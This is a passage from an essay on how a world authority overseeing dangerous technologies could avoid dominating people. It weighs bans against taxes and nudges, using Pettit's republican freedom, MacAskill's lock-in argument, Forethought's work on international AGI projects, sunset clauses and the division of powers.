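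Yudkowsky suggests a world with better basic rules that are stable and simple enough for people to use, but without "meddling gods". People learn how gravity works and design aeroplanes accordingly, rather than praying to it to spare them. If the improved rules made it impossible to build a weapon that could end civilisation, they would be stricter than any ban, because nobody could break them. This argument for freedom therefore favours a few fixed limits over constant small adjustments. One reader of *Free to Optimize* objected that the rules people want may be too complicated to work without an intelligence applying them, in which case an overseer would still be needed.

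### A kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit defends an idea of freedom that he traces to ancient Rome. On this view, people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their basic choices at will. In an interview with Persuasion, he described the Romans' example of a slave whose master is so kind and gullible that the slave does almost anything he likes. The Romans still considered the slave unfree, because he had a master.

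In *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026), interference includes removing an option, penalising it, and deceiving or manipulating the person who chooses, so bans, taxes and hidden persuasion all count. Domination is the power to interfere in any of these ways more or less at will, whether or not anyone uses it. An employer who could fire workers for their political opinions dominates them even if they speak freely at every election, because their freedom to speak depends on the employer's permission.

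By this standard, even a light tax can be a heavy burden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* quotes Joseph Priestley, who wrote in 1769 that if the English could make the American colonists pay one penny, they could also make them pay their last penny. A singleton that charges 1% but could charge anything therefore dominates everyone it taxes, whereas an inspectorate may dominate nobody if it enforces one strict ban that it has no power to change.

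Pettit gives an example of a hard constraint that leaves someone free. Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her tonight, but he is following her instructions, and she can have the keys back tomorrow. A civilisation could in principle give an overseer control of some dangerous technology on similar terms. The notice period would have to be long enough to outlast a panic or an arms race, and people would need some way of making the overseer return control.

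Freedom depends on how much the rules forbid as well as on who controls them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary community in which known and properly controlled rules regulate the tiniest details of life. Nobody there is at the mercy of anyone's whims, but they have almost nothing left to choose. Most people lose nothing when one kind of virus experiment is forbidden, but they would lose a great deal if every new way of life were.

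Pettit also distinguishes power someone has from power they might acquire. If a government builds a worldwide surveillance system and leaves it switched off, whoever can switch it on at will already dominates everyone. A treaty inspectorate that might one day seize such a system does not yet dominate them, though people should worry about it in proportion to how likely a seizure is.

One of Pettit's conditions for a state that doesn't dominate its citizens is that it lets them leave. People who disliked a world authority would have nowhere else to go, so they would need better protection from it than from an ordinary government.

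### The watching that a ban requires

The argument that bans are more dangerous starts from enforcement. A tax can be useful even if a tenth of the people who owe it never pay, but a ban meant to prevent an act that could kill everyone may fail if it misses a single offender. If a thousand people will attempt the act over some period, an authority that wants a 90% chance of stopping them all has to stop each one with a probability of about 99.99%.

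To do that, it would have to watch a lot of innocent people. If it monitored eight billion people and wrongly suspected only one in a thousand each year, it would have eight million false suspects a year, or eight thousand for every real attacker. Its officers would need the power to search or detain people on weak evidence, and a corrupt officer could use that power against anyone.

Someone the authority wrongly taxes can at least pay and carry on, as under Bostrom's scheme. But the amount of monitoring needed depends mainly on the hazard. An authority that used a tax to prevent the same thousand attacks would have to find the same people, and it would also need police because some of them wouldn't care about money. A ban can also require very little monitoring, since inspectors can look for large chip factories or uranium plants without listening to anyone's conversations. The danger is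 greatest when the forbidden act is easy to hide and almost anyone could do it.

### Open incentives and hidden influence

An overseer could also influence people's choices without bans or taxes. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended "nudges", policies that predictably change people's behaviour without forbidding anything or significantly changing their economic incentives. The standard example is a company that enrols its staff in a pension scheme unless they opt out. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in 2001 that automatic enrolment at one large American company raised participation among recently hired workers from 49% to 86%.

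The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that some nudges work by exploiting flaws in people's reasoning. Such nudges leave people every option but reduce their control over which one they choose. The philosopher Luc Bovens observed that many nudges work best when people don't notice them. An open penalty leaves people's control intact, because they can see it, resent it and decide whether to pay.

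Thaler and Sunstein answer that some influence is unavoidable, since a form has to have some default. Under their publicity principle, a government should never use a method it couldn't or wouldn't defend openly to its own citizens. A nudge can still work when people know about it. George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) told people filling in forms about their end-of-life care that the researchers had chosen a default answer, and many still kept it.

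The publicity principle is a good way to separate acceptable soft steering from manipulation. A carbon tax still works after the government has announced it. A secret campaign to make people lose interest in settling space might not work once announced, and while it stayed secret nobody could vote against it or challenge it in court. Pettit would say that the people it targeted were dominated even if they never found out.

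Hidden influence may matter more over centuries than in ordinary policy. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) found that 126 trials by two American nudge units changed behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points. An effect of that size is far too small to stop a determined attacker, but if early choices reinforce themselves, as in the urn example, a small, repeated bias in schools or news could eventually shape what nearly everyone values.

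### How either kind of overseer could become the catastrophe

An overseer that enforces bans needs soldiers, inspectors and information about everybody, which a tyrant would also need. Someone could seize them in a coup, or an elected leader could refuse to give them up. The overseer might also ban something that civilisation later turns out to need, which could lead to the stagnation that Carlsmith fears from top-down control.

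Failure under a soft overseer might be harder to notice. Suppose it subsidises the minds it believes are conscious and taxes those it believes are not. If it has the two groups reversed, the conscious minds slowly disappear. There is no massacre to protest against, and each year fewer victims are left to complain. Hanson similarly fears that a competent world government could please its residents while humanity dwindled.

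In both cases, the worst outcome depends on the overseer keeping power for a very long time. In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill explains how this could happen even if nobody at first knew how to make power permanent, through a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A world government whose leaders are secure for ten years uses that time to become secure for another twenty, then uses the twenty to become secure for another forty, and so on.

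Suppose the first ten years are certain, and the government then has to extend its hold on power again and again.

| Each extension | Chance of losing power each time | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 10% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| Twice as long as the last | 10% | 53% | 19% |
| Twice as long as the last | 10% at first, halving each time | 82% | 81% |

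If the government extends its rule ten years at a time, it has to succeed 99 times to last a thousand years. If each extension is twice as long as the last, it needs only six, or sixteen to last a million years. When the chance of losing power also halves each time, nearly all the danger to the regime comes in its first few decades. Steadily falling risks can therefore preserve a tyranny, just as they let a civilisation survive for ever.

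The doubling is an assumption, and real rulers have often become weaker as their friends died and their enemies learned. MacAskill expects advanced AI to remove many of those weaknesses. He also thinks leaders will have respectable reasons to hold on to power a little longer. Surveillance introduced to stop people making biological weapons would also help protect the government, and giving up power might look reckless if a worse group could take it. The point of no return could come long before anyone can lock in a constitution for ever.

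### An AI project that becomes a government

A world authority might arise without anyone deciding to create one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would follow if the first project to build AGI very quickly went on to build superintelligence. By default, the project's board would decide what its systems were for. If those systems could automate almost the whole economy, raise an army and disarm other countries without bloodshed, the board would in effect govern the world unless it chose to hand power back.

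How likely a project is to end up in charge depends on how fast AI improves and for how long, and on whether the project needs anything from outsiders. A private company is the least likely to end up in charge, because its own government could seize it first. Other countries might restrain a government's project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. If progress is slower, competitors catch up and the project remains an ordinary company or agency.

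Forethought thinks one reason to prefer a project run jointly by several democratic governments is that if one became authoritarian, the others could resist. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so that none could gain votes by creating digital citizens. But fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed. Countries outside the project would get large benefits and credible assurances about their independence, partly so that they wouldn't attack it in fear. Forethought offers these ideas tentatively and doesn't claim that such a project would be best overall.

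Even an overseer that intended to disappear would frighten people. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background and vanishes once nobody needs it. Hanson replied that many people would see the attempt to build it as an act of war against them. This is a serious problem for any overseer that promises to give up its power later, because everyone else has to trust that promise while the overseer is at its strongest.

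### Putting an end date on power

A government can make that promise more believable by accepting an end date in advance. Forethought recommends that an international AGI project begin under temporary rules, which its members would have to renegotiate after a set number of years. Its precedent is Intelsat, the satellite organisation that countries founded under interim agreements in 1964. Permanent agreements replaced these in 1973, and the United States, which had started with about 61% of the votes, accepted a limit of 40%. But Intelsat's other members had bargaining power because they could still refuse to cooperate or launch their own satellites, whereas countries that an AGI project had already disarmed would have no such power.

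A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, but they often renew it out of habit or fear. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress passed a law that gave investigators new surveillance powers, with sixteen of its provisions set to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent. It repeatedly extended another, on business records, before letting it lapse in 2020. The government had secretly used that provision for years to collect Americans' phone records in bulk.

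Sunset clauses suit incentives better than they suit bans. If a levy on a slow-growing danger lapses for two years, the danger grows a little and legislators can restore the levy. Britain's income tax has formally been temporary since 1842. Parliament must renew it every year, so a government that lost Parliament's support couldn't keep collecting it. A ban on something that could kill everyone should not lapse because of a missed vote. It would be safer to keep the ban and put the end date on the enforcers' jobs, budgets and emergency powers, with a successor ready to take over.

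An end date is useful only if it comes before the overseer can ignore it. If the overseer can no longer be removed after six years, a review after two years may work, but ten years is too late.

### Dividing power, publishing aims and keeping a short list

Pettit thinks the only way to keep a state from picking on particular people is to divide its powers among bodies that check each other. For a ban, one body could decide what is forbidden, another could inspect, a third could use force, and independent courts could hear appeals. Suppose three such bodies each have a 5% chance of becoming corrupt in a decade, independently of one another. If abusing the system takes all three, the chance that they all become corrupt is one in eight thousand. But if any one of them can block action, there is about a 14% chance that at least one becomes corrupt and can stop the ban from working.

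Division therefore suits slow decisions, such as changing a tax or adding a new prohibition, better than emergencies. In an emergency, inspectors could be allowed to halt a suspected experiment for a few days on their own authority, but need the courts' agreement for anything longer. The divided bodies also have to be independent in practice, since three that all relied on the same AI system for advice could fail together.

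Courts and elections still leave the problem of who checks the checkers. Some critics object that if the people together can control the state, they could use the same power to dominate any individual. Pettit replies by contrasting a local council, which can make plans for new situations, with lifeguards, who have ready plans for only a few emergencies, such as a swimmer caught in a current. He argues that voters are like the lifeguards, because they can challenge or remove a government but have no procedure for persecuting a neighbour. His reply is convincing about the procedures he describes, but a majority can still elect a government that will persecute the neighbour for them.

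The comparison also supports limiting an overseer to a short list of hazards. An inspectorate that may act only against smallpox and nuclear weapons, for example, is like the lifeguards, while one that may act against anything it considers a threat to civilisation is more like the council, except that it also has an army. Pettit notes that even lifeguards would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

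Limiting the overseer to a short list of powers suits bans, because people can name the few acts that might be fatal. It suits soft steering less well, since one reason for using taxes is to deal with dangers that nobody predicted. For taxes, limits on their size and on how quickly they can rise would probably protect people better. With either kind of limit, a new danger may fall outside the overseer's powers, or officials may stretch those powers to cover almost anything. MacAskill warns that even a worldwide commitment to a few minimal moral norms could gradually lead to much more extensive lock-in.

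Publishing the overseer's aims and methods is most useful for soft steering, because an influence on people's choices is easy to hide. People need to know about a ban to obey it, but officials can keep the surveillance behind it secret, as American officials did when they collected phone records. Publication can also be dangerous, because an authority that forbids a particular change to a virus and explains why may teach an attacker which change to make. Independent judges could examine such rules in private, but everyone else would then have to trust the judges.
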